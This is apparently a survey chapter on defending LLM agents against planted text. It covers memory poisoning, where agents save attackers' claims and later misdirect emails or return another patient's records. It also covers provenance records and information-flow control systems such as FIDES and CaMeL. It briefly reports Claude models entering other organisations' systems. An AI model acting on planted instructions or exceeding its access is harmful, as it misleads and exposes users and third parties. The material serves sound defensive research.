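AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community devoted to data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Misinformation groups of this kind once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But as with the hot-dog ranking, the claim probably came from retrieved pages rather than from training. The same doubt applies to the audits of the Pravda network wherever a chatbot could search. If a chatbot repeated the false answer with search switched off, the answer would probably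 have come from training, though this test could not identify the page responsible.

For products that retrieve documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes instructions planted in what the system reads as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. The faster feedback available to attackers supports this view. An attacker who plants a web page for a search assistant can check the result within a day and revise the page if it fails. With text planted for training, the attacker may wait months for the next model, without knowing whether the filters kept the text or whether post-training removed its effect.

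## Agent memory: outside text that becomes the system's own notes

*Promotion by memory* occurs when an agent saves something from outside text as its own note and later relies on that note as existing knowledge. This lets an agent save a stranger's sentence in one session and act on it in the next, without retraining.

### How a sentence outlives its source

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an assistant that reads an email claiming that a colleague has a new address, and saves the address. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the software finds the new address in the notes and adds it to the context, and the message goes to the attacker.

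Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two functions, which amount to:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t) \qquad\qquad c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1})$$

Here $\tau_t$ is everything that happened in session $t$, and $U$ is the step that updates the notes $M$. In the next session, $\rho$ selects the notes $c_{t+1}$ that suit the user's new request $x_{t+1}$. The email is part of $\tau_t$, but only the notes pass into the next session, so anything $U$ leaves out of them, such as the sender's name, is lost.

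In many systems, a model updates the notes and rewrites what it saves. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up in which the program that wrote the notes received only the user's request and the assistant's reply, never the outside document. A planted statement about the user still reached the notes through the assistant's reply in 54% to 86% of tests with five of the six assistants, and in 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

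A planted note has to be saved to an assistant's memory only once, whereas an ordinary injection must be in the context each time it takes effect and ends with the session. By the time the note takes effect, the page or email it came from may be weeks old, so a scanner that checks incoming text won't detect it. The note also has more authority than its source, because a statement about the user's preferences looks odd on a web page but normal in an assistant's list of saved preferences.

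### Who can write to which notes

| Kind of memory | What the agent saves | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences and facts about the user | Seat preferences, contacts, working habits | The user, and anyone whose text seems worth remembering |
| Summaries of past sessions | A shortened version of the conversation and what the agent read | The author of anything in that session |
| Records of successful tasks | Steps that worked, for reuse | Anyone who can add a step to a task or describe a false past success |
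| Memory shared between users or agents | Any of the above | Every user, and the authors of everything their agents read |

Agents often save notes without a request from the user. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that system prompts tend to tell the agent to save whatever is relevant or important, so an outsider can try to get text saved by making it seem so. The software also generates summaries when the context fills up or the session ends, usually without any rule about sources. The model tends to keep points that came up repeatedly, so an attacker can repeat a claim to get it into the summary.

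Records of successful tasks can do more damage because the agent follows them as procedures. Some agents revise these procedures as they use them. Dash and colleagues warn that this can make a planted step more entrenched, since the agent treats each error-free run as evidence that the procedure works.

### From ChatGPT's memory to shared medical records

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. That September, he published a version of the attack in which the planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send later conversations to an outside server through image links. ForcedLeak used the same channel a year later. OpenAI blocked the image links from sending data out, but outside text could still make ChatGPT save memories.

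Rehberger targeted one person's notes, while MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), published by Shen Dong and colleagues in 2025, targets memory that many users share. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-tested it in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), using an agent that looks up patient records for hospital staff. The agent saves past questions with its answers and uses similar ones as examples when it answers new questions. An attacker with an ordinary account asks questions that include a plausible reason to look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A. The agent works this into its answer and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the explanation, until the saved exchange looks routine. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent may find that exchange and return patient B's data.

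The original study reported that more than 95% of attempts got a bad record into memory, and that more than 70% led to a wrong answer on most datasets. It assumed that users share one memory, that the agent saves their exchanges automatically, and that the memory holds little else. Sunil and colleagues found that with an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 53% against a small Llama model. When the memory already held six genuine records, the rates fell to about 7% and zero.

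The agent fetched the three records whose wording was closest to the doctor's question. Two of the six genuine records were about patient A, and they resembled the question more closely than the planted record, which also mentioned patient B. When the agent fetched ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o mini rose to 38%. Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital system with millions of records. But the protection came from records about the same patient, so it would be much weaker for a patient nobody had asked about before. The test also covered only one pair of patients.

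### Companies that write to their visitors' assistants

Microsoft (2026) found businesses using AI assistants' memory for advertising. Some websites have "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompts Microsoft collected contain requests to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons are advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

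Microsoft did not measure whether any of this changed an assistant's answers. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The figure of 50 counts prompts, not clicks or saved notes. The findings are good evidence that companies are trying to write to people's assistants, but they don't show whether those attempts succeed.

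These prompts appear in the box where the user normally types, so the assistant has good reason to treat them as the user's own request. To be useful, a record of origin would have to show that a link had filled in the text, rather than name the user as the source.

A saved recommendation can also lead an assistant to trust more than the company intended. Microsoft notes that many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and that an assistant told to trust a site may give extra weight to what strangers post there.

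### Tests that start with notes already in memory

Several experiments in 2026 gave agents a memory that already held genuine notes, as a real user's would. Torres and colleagues had each agent process five days of simulated emails, meetings and calendar events, then sent planted emails and calendar invitations to five memory designs, each running on four models. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour in about 60% of the cases where they later retrieved it. The failures to save it all occurred in the two designs that rewrite content before storing it, and *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack built to get past that kind of selective saving.

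Pulipaka and colleagues ran half of their tests with genuine notes already in memory, which made no consistent difference to whether the assistant saved a planted note. Across a mix of attacks and defences, GPT-5.5 saved it in 28.5% of tests without existing notes and 28.4% with them. With the strongest attack and no defence, the rate for false statements about the user was 99.8%. The subject of the later request mattered far more, since in conversations the software fetched the planted note for at least 90% of requests on the same subject but at most 8% of unrelated ones.

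They also tried 25 attacks on each of the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They had picked these from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result suggests that the laboratory set-up was realistic but doesn't mean that 96% of all attempts would succeed.

Yang and colleagues tested a full memory most directly. They planted one piece of text in the result of a tool call, then had the agent do a series of ordinary tasks. In one version, the agent's memory already contained notes from about 48 conversations. Four of the five memory systems still stored the planted text more than 95% of the time, but it was now one of many more notes that could be retrieved, and it affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system. Because each run had up to 60 tasks, even with that low rate one system, Memora, did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45%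 of runs, while another, Letta, never did.

| Experiment | Genuine notes in memory | Effect of the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues | None | 62% wrong answers with GPT-4o mini |
| Sunil and colleagues | Six records, two about the same patient | 7% wrong answers with GPT-4o mini |
| Torres and colleagues | A simulated working week | Changed behaviour in about 60% of retrievals |
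| Pulipaka and colleagues | A set of benign notes | Changed 41% to 74% of conversations on the same subject, counting every stage of the attack |
| Yang and colleagues | Notes from about 48 conversations | Took effect at least once in 0% to 45% of runs |

Genuine notes therefore do little to stop an agent from saving a planted note, and protect it mainly by being retrieved in place of the planted one. An attacker can weaken that protection by wording the planted note like the requests it is meant to influence, as Torres and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues both did. The steep drop that Sunil and colleagues found is probably not typical of these newer attacks.

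The protection also depends on how the agent uses its notes. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same model. Hermes saves more freely and loads its saved notes at the start of every session, so a planted note doesn't have to compete for retrieval. OpenClaw searches its notes only when the agent decides to. Hermes saved the planted text in 67% of tests and acted on 65% of what it had saved, while OpenClaw saved it in 34% of tests and acted on 17% of what it had saved. Combining the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. The text in the email, Slack and web tests was labeled as untrusted outside data, but the label alone did not prevent these results.

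### Defences for saved notes

Developers can try to keep planted text out of memory with the methods they use against other injections, but these work less well here. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of planted texts that contained a recognisable command, but 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find better instructions for the assistant, and Kimi K2.6 then saved planted text 6% of the time instead of 95%. An attacker who adapted to the new instructions raised the rate to 65%.

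#### Storing the source with each note

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast from a document one day and uses it in a report three days later. A tracking tool that keeps its labels only during a session cannot connect the report to the document. The tool has to save the label with the note and restore it when the agent retrieves the note.

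The software then has to do something useful with the label. In one of the saving policies that Torres and colleagues designed, a model scores each proposed note and ordinary code calculates its risk:

$$V = t\,(1-o)$$

The type $t$ is 1 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0.1 for contact information. The origin $o$ is 1 for the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source. The code rejects a note if $V$ is 0.6 or more, so it rejects an instruction from an untrusted email, which scores 0.8. But a preference cannot score above 0.5, so it passes this check wherever it came from. A false new address for a colleague, sent in an untrusted email, scores 0.08 and also passes.

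A separate usefulness score can still reject such notes, though not if the model considers them essential. Torres and colleagues also designed a stricter policy, which asks whether a note could redirect messages, and a second check when the agent retrieves it. They report that their defences greatly reduced the attack's success at little cost to the agent's usefulness. Still, the arithmetic shows the danger of treating the source as one number among several. A firm limit would be safer, for example that an address from an outside email may never determine where a confidential document goes. (A digital signature on the note would not help, because the agent would sign the planted note as readily as a true one.)

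#### Asking the user

An assistant can ask the user before it saves a note. None of these experiments measured how well that works, but it should work better for a note that the user prefers aisle seats, which she can confirm herself, than for a note that a colleague has changed address, which she may have to ask about. If asked too often, users would also learn to approve notes without reading them. Copilot lets users view and delete saved notes, but this helps only those who check them.

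#### Expiry

Sunil and colleagues proposed giving each note a trust score that falls as the note ages. Their test mainly revealed problems with the initial score. When GPT-4o mini did the scoring, the system rejected all 23 proposed notes, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 notes with a perfect score, 54 of which were planted. Notes with the highest starting score would also take the longest to expire. Age is a poor guide to trust because a note about a user's allergy may be the oldest in the store and the most important.

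#### Separate stores

A separate memory for each user would stop MINJA from affecting other people's answers, but hospital staff would lose the benefit of one another's questions, which is the reason the agent shares its memory. The agent could also divide a single user's notes, keeping the user's own statements in one store and notes on outside documents in another. It could load the user's statements automatically and consult the other store only for information.

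#### Undoing what a bad note led to

Deleting a planted note may not remove its influence. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an agent that acted on such a note often wrote a new note describing what it had done. With their strongest attacks, some or all of the planted text came from later notes in 37% to 63% of the sessions where it resurfaced, even though the software excluded retrieved notes from what it saved. The newer copies would also restart any expiry period.

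To find these copies, the software has to record which notes were in the context whenever the agent wrote a new one. A list of cited sources is not enough. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from whatever influenced it, and notes that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. Because a record of influence includes every note that was in the context, a clean-up would also remove or recheck many harmless ones. The clean-up could not recall an email that the agent had already sent.

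### A true preference and a planted one in the same summary

Suppose a user tells her travel assistant that she prefers aisle seats. In the same session, the assistant reads a hotel page containing the false claim that she always books through a certain agency. When the session ends, the assistant saves a single sentence: the user prefers aisle seats and books through that agency.

No single source label suits this note, because it combines the user's seat preference with an agency's claim from an outside page. If the note is labelled as coming from the user, the agency's claim is treated as her preference. If it is labelled as coming from the outside page, as the usual rule for derived data would require, the assistant can no longer rely on it to choose an aisle seat. Expiry or deletion removes her preference along with the claim. If the assistant asks her to confirm the note, she may approve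 all of it because she recognises her seat preference.

Splitting the sentence in two helps only if each half is attributed to the right source. Dash and colleagues list attribution as a weakness of language models, which cannot reliably identify a statement's source when several sources share a context. Ordinary software, however, can identify which messages the user typed. It could give only those messages to a model, in a separate context, and ask for her preferences. The output would include the aisle seat, with a reliable source, but not the agency, because the page would not be in the model's context. The software would also have to leave out any text that a link had filled in.

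This method works poorly for messages that depend on earlier ones. If the user replies "yes, always do that", her reply makes sense only with the assistant's proposal, which may have come from the page. Dash and colleagues tested planted text triggered by an ordinary yes from the user, and the agents saved it in 68% of tests on OpenClaw and 76% on Hermes. In such cases the assistant could state the preference in full, name the page it came from, and ask her whether to save it.

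If someone later discovers the planted half, the software could rebuild the summary from the original session without the hotel page, and the new summary would still include the aisle seat. That requires keeping the full conversation, including anything the user expected the assistant to forget.

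## Provenance tracking: recording where text came from

The software needs a record that the hotel page was in the session to rebuild the travel assistant's summary without it. *Provenance* is a record of where data came from and what happened to it since. Keeping this record does not restrict anything by itself. Recording the sender's address on the Jira issue would not have protected the secret key unless a program had used the address to block the attack.

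Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, give a small example of a record that a program does act on. An agent compiles a bibliography, and the developer wants every entry to come from DBLP, a public database of computer science papers. The agent works by writing short programs, and a checker examines each one before it runs. An entry fetched from DBLP has a special type that the agent's code cannot create or alter, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts no other type. The agent therefore can't invent a paper, though it can still choose an irrelevant one, and any mistake in DBLP goes straight into the file. (Information-flow control extends such rules to data throughout a system.)

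This works because the agent passes on each entry intact. Agents shorten, reword and combine most of the text they handle, and how useful a provenance record is after that depends on the size of the pieces of text it describes.

### Documents, passages and words

| Record kept for each | After someone copies a sentence | After a paraphrase or translation | After a summary of several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
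| Document | Names the document, but not the sentence's author | Still names the document | Lists every document the model received |
| Passage | Names the passage | Still names the passage | Lists the passages, but not which claim came from which |
| Word | Names the author of each word | Credits whoever reworded the text | Credits whoever wrote the summary |

A document-level record lists the documents given to the model, so it stays accurate even if the model rewords them. If the software records that it gave the model ten tickets, that remains true whatever the summary contains. But the record is imprecise about who wrote the text, since a single Wikipedia article may have hundreds of authors.

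Word-level records are precise, but they can mislead once someone rewords the text. An editor who tidies up a vandal's false sentence becomes the author of the new words, so the claim appears under a more reputable name. Translation does the same to a whole article because it replaces every word. Agents add to the problem when they write. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes tests in simulated environments where OpenAI's testers found planted instructions that made agents copy those instructions into email replies, files and Slack posts. The agent is recorded as the author of each copy, unless the record also includes what the agent had been reading.

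The right level of detail depends on what is at stake. Wang and colleagues suggest that for low-risk question answering it may be enough to link each claim to a source afterwards, while a high-impact action may need a record for each value the agent fills in. For the email to Bob, the record would show that his address came from the meeting notes, which is more useful than a list of everything the agent read.

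### Who wrote each word of a wiki article

Wikis are the best place to keep word-level records, because the software saves every version and editors mostly add and delete text without rewriting the rest. WikiTrust, a system from the University of California, Santa Cruz, used those versions to estimate how far readers should trust each word. Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues explained the method in *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (2008). Authors gained reputation when their edits lasted and lost it when others quickly undid them. A new word started with a fraction of its author's reputation. When a later editor left the word alone, its trust rose, in simplified form, by

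$$t' = t + c\,(R - t) \quad \text{if } R > t$$

where $t$ is the word's trust, $R$ the editor's reputation and $c$ a constant between 0 and 1. Readers saw low-trust words on an orange background.

In a test on English Wikipedia, words in the bottom half of the trust scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of what editors deleted in the next version. A word in that half had a 33% chance of being deleted in the next version, compared with 1.9% for words in general.

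WikiTrust was therefore good at predicting what editors would remove, which is not the same as finding falsehoods. This test counts a hoax that nobody notices as a success. The hoax also gains trust whenever a respected editor fixes something else on the page, even if that editor hasn't read it. A merged code comment gains trust in the same way, because nobody objected to it.

WikiWho, which Flöck and Acosta presented in 2014, finds each word's origin but does not assess its quality. It compares every new version with the earlier ones, matching whole paragraphs first, then sentences, then words. Because it checks more than the latest version, text that is restored after a vandal deletes it is still credited to its original author. In Flöck and Acosta's test on 240 words from English Wikipedia whose origins people had established by hand, WikiWho was right 95% of the time on average, more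 than ten percentage points better than the best earlier method.

Readers could use WikiTrust through a browser extension, but Wikipedia never made it part of the site, and the project faded in the early 2010s. WikiWho has lasted longer. Wikimedia used its data to build Who Wrote That?, a browser extension that shows who added a passage and when.

A search assistant could use the same data to leave out sentences that are only minutes old. That would keep out much vandalism but make the assistant slow to report a death or an election result, when the user wants the newest sentence.

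### What training-data audits found

Training collections seldom come with a comparable history. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets used to adapt language models. The group traced each dataset's sources, creators and licence, and compared its findings with the information on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and their licence information had error rates above 50%.

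People assembled these datasets deliberately and published them under a name, so records for individual scraped pages are unlikely to be better. Even a correct licence would not show whether a text can be trusted, because it only covers who may use the text, and a stranger can put a free licence on a false claim.

A finer search is possible when a developer publishes all its training data. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds exact matches in the training data for phrases in an answer by one of the institute's open models, within seconds. It gives an investigator somewhere to start, but it misses a page if the model has reworded the page's claim.

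Two laws now require AI developers to disclose some information about their training data. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, large companies list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. A California law in effect since 1 January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

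Both laws mainly help people find out whether a company used their work. They do little for someone investigating a planted text. A comment on a small blog would probably fall outside the top 10%, and for a comment on a large site, the summary would name the site but not the commenter.

### Showing the model where text came from

A developer can also state a text's origin in the context and rely on the model to take it into account. The simplest way is to put tags, called *delimiters*, before and after outside text and instruct the model to ignore any commands between them. But an outsider who knows the closing tag can include it in their text, so that whatever they write after it appears to be outside the marked area.

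In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed *spotlighting*, which marks outside text throughout. For example, the software can replace every space with a special character, so that no part of the text looks like the user's own words, or it can encode the whole text in a form the model can decode. In their experiments with OpenAI's GPT models, spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks from more than 50% to less than 2%.

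The same year, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow *instruction priorities*. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a web page or tool result. The training improved the model's defence against system prompt extraction by 63%.

In 2025, researchers defeated most of the published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Shi and colleagues also found that small changes to an attack could get past many defences that had done well against a fixed set of attacks.

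#### The newest rates

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection since then. Against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In a later Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, The Decoder reports, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, from September 2026, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reported.

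Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, released in October, had 99.99% resistance on a test of instruction priorities but 97.13% resistance to instructions in outside content. The second figure comes from a blog's reading of OpenAI's system card. The companies use different tests, so these numbers do not show whose model is safer.

Results also vary with the task. VentureBeat reports that in one coding environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The product's safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure to 57.1%.

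High scores have made the usual tests less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated these tests, so the company trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

#### What the marks leave out

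Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 resists instructions in web pages and tool results better than before, but resists them less well in text that users paste in. Pasted text arrives in the user's turn, which the model has learned to treat as the user's wishes. The chat window could label pasted text for the model, but a user who pastes in a colleague's request may well want the assistant to carry it out.

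Some attacks contain no command that a provenance mark could expose. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Johann Rehberger succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries against Claude Code, after a commissioned test had recorded no successes. Rehberger arranged his website so that the model's ordinary steps for reading the page ended in running the attacker's file, without the site ever telling the model to do anything harmful.

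Spotlighting and instruction priorities make a model less likely to obey commands on a shop's page, but they give it no reason to doubt a false guarantee stated there, because a false claim contains no command.

### Tracing influence through an agent's work

An investigator usually wants to know which inputs a model used, but a record of inputs shows only which ones it could have used. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 71 works on the subject, classify links between a source and an action by how they were identified. The agent's software can log a link directly, for example when a tool returns a document. A person or a model can infer one afterwards. The agent can also declare one, as when it cites a page. This is the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it ignored or act on a note it never mentions. Its written reasoning has the same weakness, because it is also text the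 model produced, not a record of the computation behind the answer.

NeuroTaint is the tracking tool, introduced earlier, that saves its labels along with an agent's notes. Cai and colleagues designed it to infer links from the log after the agent has finished. For each consequential action, it works through a series of checks, starting with the cheapest:

- It adds a unique code to outside text as the agent reads it, then looks for the code in the action, which reveals direct copying.
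- It looks for stretches of text that the source and the action share.
- It compares their embeddings, to find text with the same meaning in different words.
- It repeats that comparison with small pieces of the source, because one planted sentence hardly affects the embedding of a long page.

If none of these finds a link, NeuroTaint uses a model to predict whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained nothing relevant. This is meant to catch influence that doesn't carry over any of the source's words, such as a search result that makes the agent choose a different tool. The answer is still a prediction, and its confidence score comes from the same model.

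#### Error rates

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 of their own scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half were designed so that outside text would influence the agent's action. The tool found 187 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. Ten of the 13 misses involved text whose wording had changed, mostly through repeated paraphrasing. Most of the false alarms came from actions that were on the same subject as the outside text or repeated information the model already had.

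They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a Microsoft system for controlling information flow, which missed 92 cases and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison favors NeuroTaint because FIDES is designed to block actions, so it treats any path from outside text to an action as a risk, even when the text had no effect. FIDES also raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the team connected it to those frameworks.

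Half the test scenarios contained real influence, a share that an investigator looking for rare cases will not see. Suppose outside text had influenced 1% of the actions under review. At the test's error rates, the share of alarms that were correct would be

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.935}{0.01 \times 0.935 + 0.99 \times 0.08} \approx 0.11$$

or about one in nine. Everyday actions should cause fewer false alarms than scenarios chosen to be confusing, so the true share would probably be higher. A second review also helps. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged which of the 203 flagged cases were unsafe, it dismissed all 16 false alarms, along with eight genuine cases.

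NeuroTaint found 93.5% of cases with a weaker model as the agent, but 52.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.7% with Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger models resisting some of the planted text, which left less influence to find. However, they counted scenarios as positive by design, even if the planted text had no effect in a given run, so these percentages do not separate cases where the model resisted the text from cases where the tool missed its influence.

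Independent tests would help, but Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from an outside source to its eventual effects.

### After the event, and before it

Records have mostly helped people find out what happened after the fact. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a July 2026 review of stored transcripts that found three occasions when Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The transcripts recorded each intrusion but did not stop it. In the Cline case, a public archive preserved the hostile issue title after its author changed it and the issue disappeared.

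StepSecurity noticed that Cline's unauthorised release had no signed record of origin. But an ordinary npm installation does not require one, so the release remained the current version for about eight hours.

Investigators also have to trust whoever keeps the log not to alter it. None of the observability and provenance systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed is described as protecting its records against later changes. Such protection matters most when investigators are examining the company that holds the log or an agent that could write to it.

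Provenance checks have prevented harm when a program ran them before a model or human readers saw the text. Wikipedia's pending changes, the cutoff for late edits in Anthropic's code action and the contributor filter in the *GitInject* tests all work this way. These checks use simple facts that the platform itself logs, namely which account made a contribution and when. Because they run before the model receives the text, they do not have to work out what the model did with it.

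## Information-flow control: rules that follow the data

Checks that run before a model receives a text can only let it in or keep it out, but many agents need outside text to do their jobs, such as support agents that read tickets and assistants that read email. Information-flow control lets the model read outside text and then restricts what the agent may do. Software labels each piece of data, copies the labels to everything derived from it, and checks them before each consequential action. This method assumes that whatever the model has read may have affected everything it writes afterwards, whereas tools that trace influence try to find out whether a text actually affected an action.

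### Labels and the rules for combining them

The method dates from the 1970s. In a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation, Kenneth Biba gave every program and file in a computer an integrity level. Biba's strict policy forbids a program from reading data below its own level or writing data above it. A looser policy in the same report lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. An agent that handles strangers' email needs the looser policy, because the strict one would stop it from opening the messages.

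Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* provided a general way to combine labels. In a lattice, any two labels combine into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Software can therefore merge the labels of any number of sources and get the same result regardless of order.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), who designed FIDES at Microsoft, apply these ideas to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Suppose a model writes $z$ after reading $x$ and $y$. Its integrity label $I$ and its set of permitted readers $R$ are

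$$I(z)=\min\big(I(x),I(y)\big)\qquad\qquad R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y)$$

where untrusted ranks below trusted. In words, $z$ is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read $z$.

Before a sink runs, the software compares the labels with the sink's policy. A consequential action, such as a payment, needs a trusted context $c$ and trusted arguments $a_1$ to $a_n$, the values filled into the request:

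$$I(c)=I(a_1)=\dots=I(a_n)=\text{trusted}$$

An action that sends data $d$ to a set of people $S$ needs

$$S\subseteq R(d)$$

so every recipient must be a permitted reader. This second rule does not stop a planted instruction from triggering an email, but it limits who can receive private data as a result.

### A refund and a reply

Suppose an employee asks an agent to deal with a customer's ticket, and the agent has a refund tool.

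| Step | Label of the context afterwards | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Trusted | Passes it to the model |
| The agent opens the ticket | Untrusted, the lower of the two labels | Allows it, because reading changes nothing |
| The agent requests an £80 refund | Untrusted | Refuses, or asks the employee to approve |

The software would block an honest customer's refund as well as a fraudster's, because its decision doesn't depend on the ticket's content. The order of the steps matters too. If the employee had named the customer and the amount herself, and the agent had requested the refund before opening the ticket, the refund would have gone through.

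For confidentiality, suppose Alex asks an assistant to answer a message from Priya. The assistant reads one email that Alex and Priya may read, and another that Alex and Marco may read. The permitted readers of its draft are

$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\}$$

The assistant may show the draft to Alex but may not send it to Priya. This applies even if the draft contains nothing from Marco's email, because the software cannot determine whether it does. To write a reply it may send to Priya, the assistant has to start again in a context that contains only the email she is allowed to read. Alternatively, Alex could read the draft and approve it for sending. This deliberate release of private data is called *declassification*, the counterpart of endorsement.

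### Keeping outside text away from the planner

These rules severely limit an ordinary agent, because reading a single email makes its context untrusted for the rest of the session. In April 2023 Willison proposed a pattern that uses two models. A *privileged* model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads outside text. A *quarantined* model reads the outside text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a named variable, and the privileged model sees only the name. For example, the privileged model can tell the software to show the user "email-summary-1" without seeing the summary.

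The pattern protects the plan but not the values used in it. In the example of the document for Bob, the quarantined model would still take his address from the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered.

In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before the agent opens any notes or email. A custom interpreter runs the program and gives each value *capabilities*, tags that record where it came from and who may read it. An address that the quarantined model finds in an email inherits the email's tags. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and the address is unknown, the interpreter asks the user before sending anything. Outside text therefore cannot add a step to the program or choose the recipient unnoticed.

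The quarantined model can be less capable than the planner. Willison points out that it could be a small model on the user's own computer, so that the company running the planner never sees the email. He worries more that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that they may approve every request out of habit.

FIDES also hides outside text in variables, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. It hides a value only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, in a list of bank transactions, the planner may see the amounts and dates, but it sees only a variable name in place of each description, because an outsider may have written the description.

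The planner can pass a hidden text to a tool unread, or open it and be labeled untrusted from then on. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the text in a format that the software enforces, such as yes or no. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model checks for a request and returns only a one-word answer to the planner. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool unread. The yes comes from untrusted text, but a FIDES policy may accept it because a single bit cannot hold an instruction.

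### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, and 36 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through planted text.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
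| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Label checks stopped every attack on both kinds of agent, while 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES with its checks switched off. Hiding text mainly helps the agent complete more tasks once the checks are on. Under the same checks, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent, and 16 points more with OpenAI's stronger reasoning model o1. Travel was the exception, because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context and the ordinary agent therefore lost nothing under the checks. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables that held the hidden text in these tasks.

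The design also adds time and expense, because each question to the quarantined model requires another turn. Costa and colleagues did not try to reduce this overhead, but they suggest sending several questions at once.

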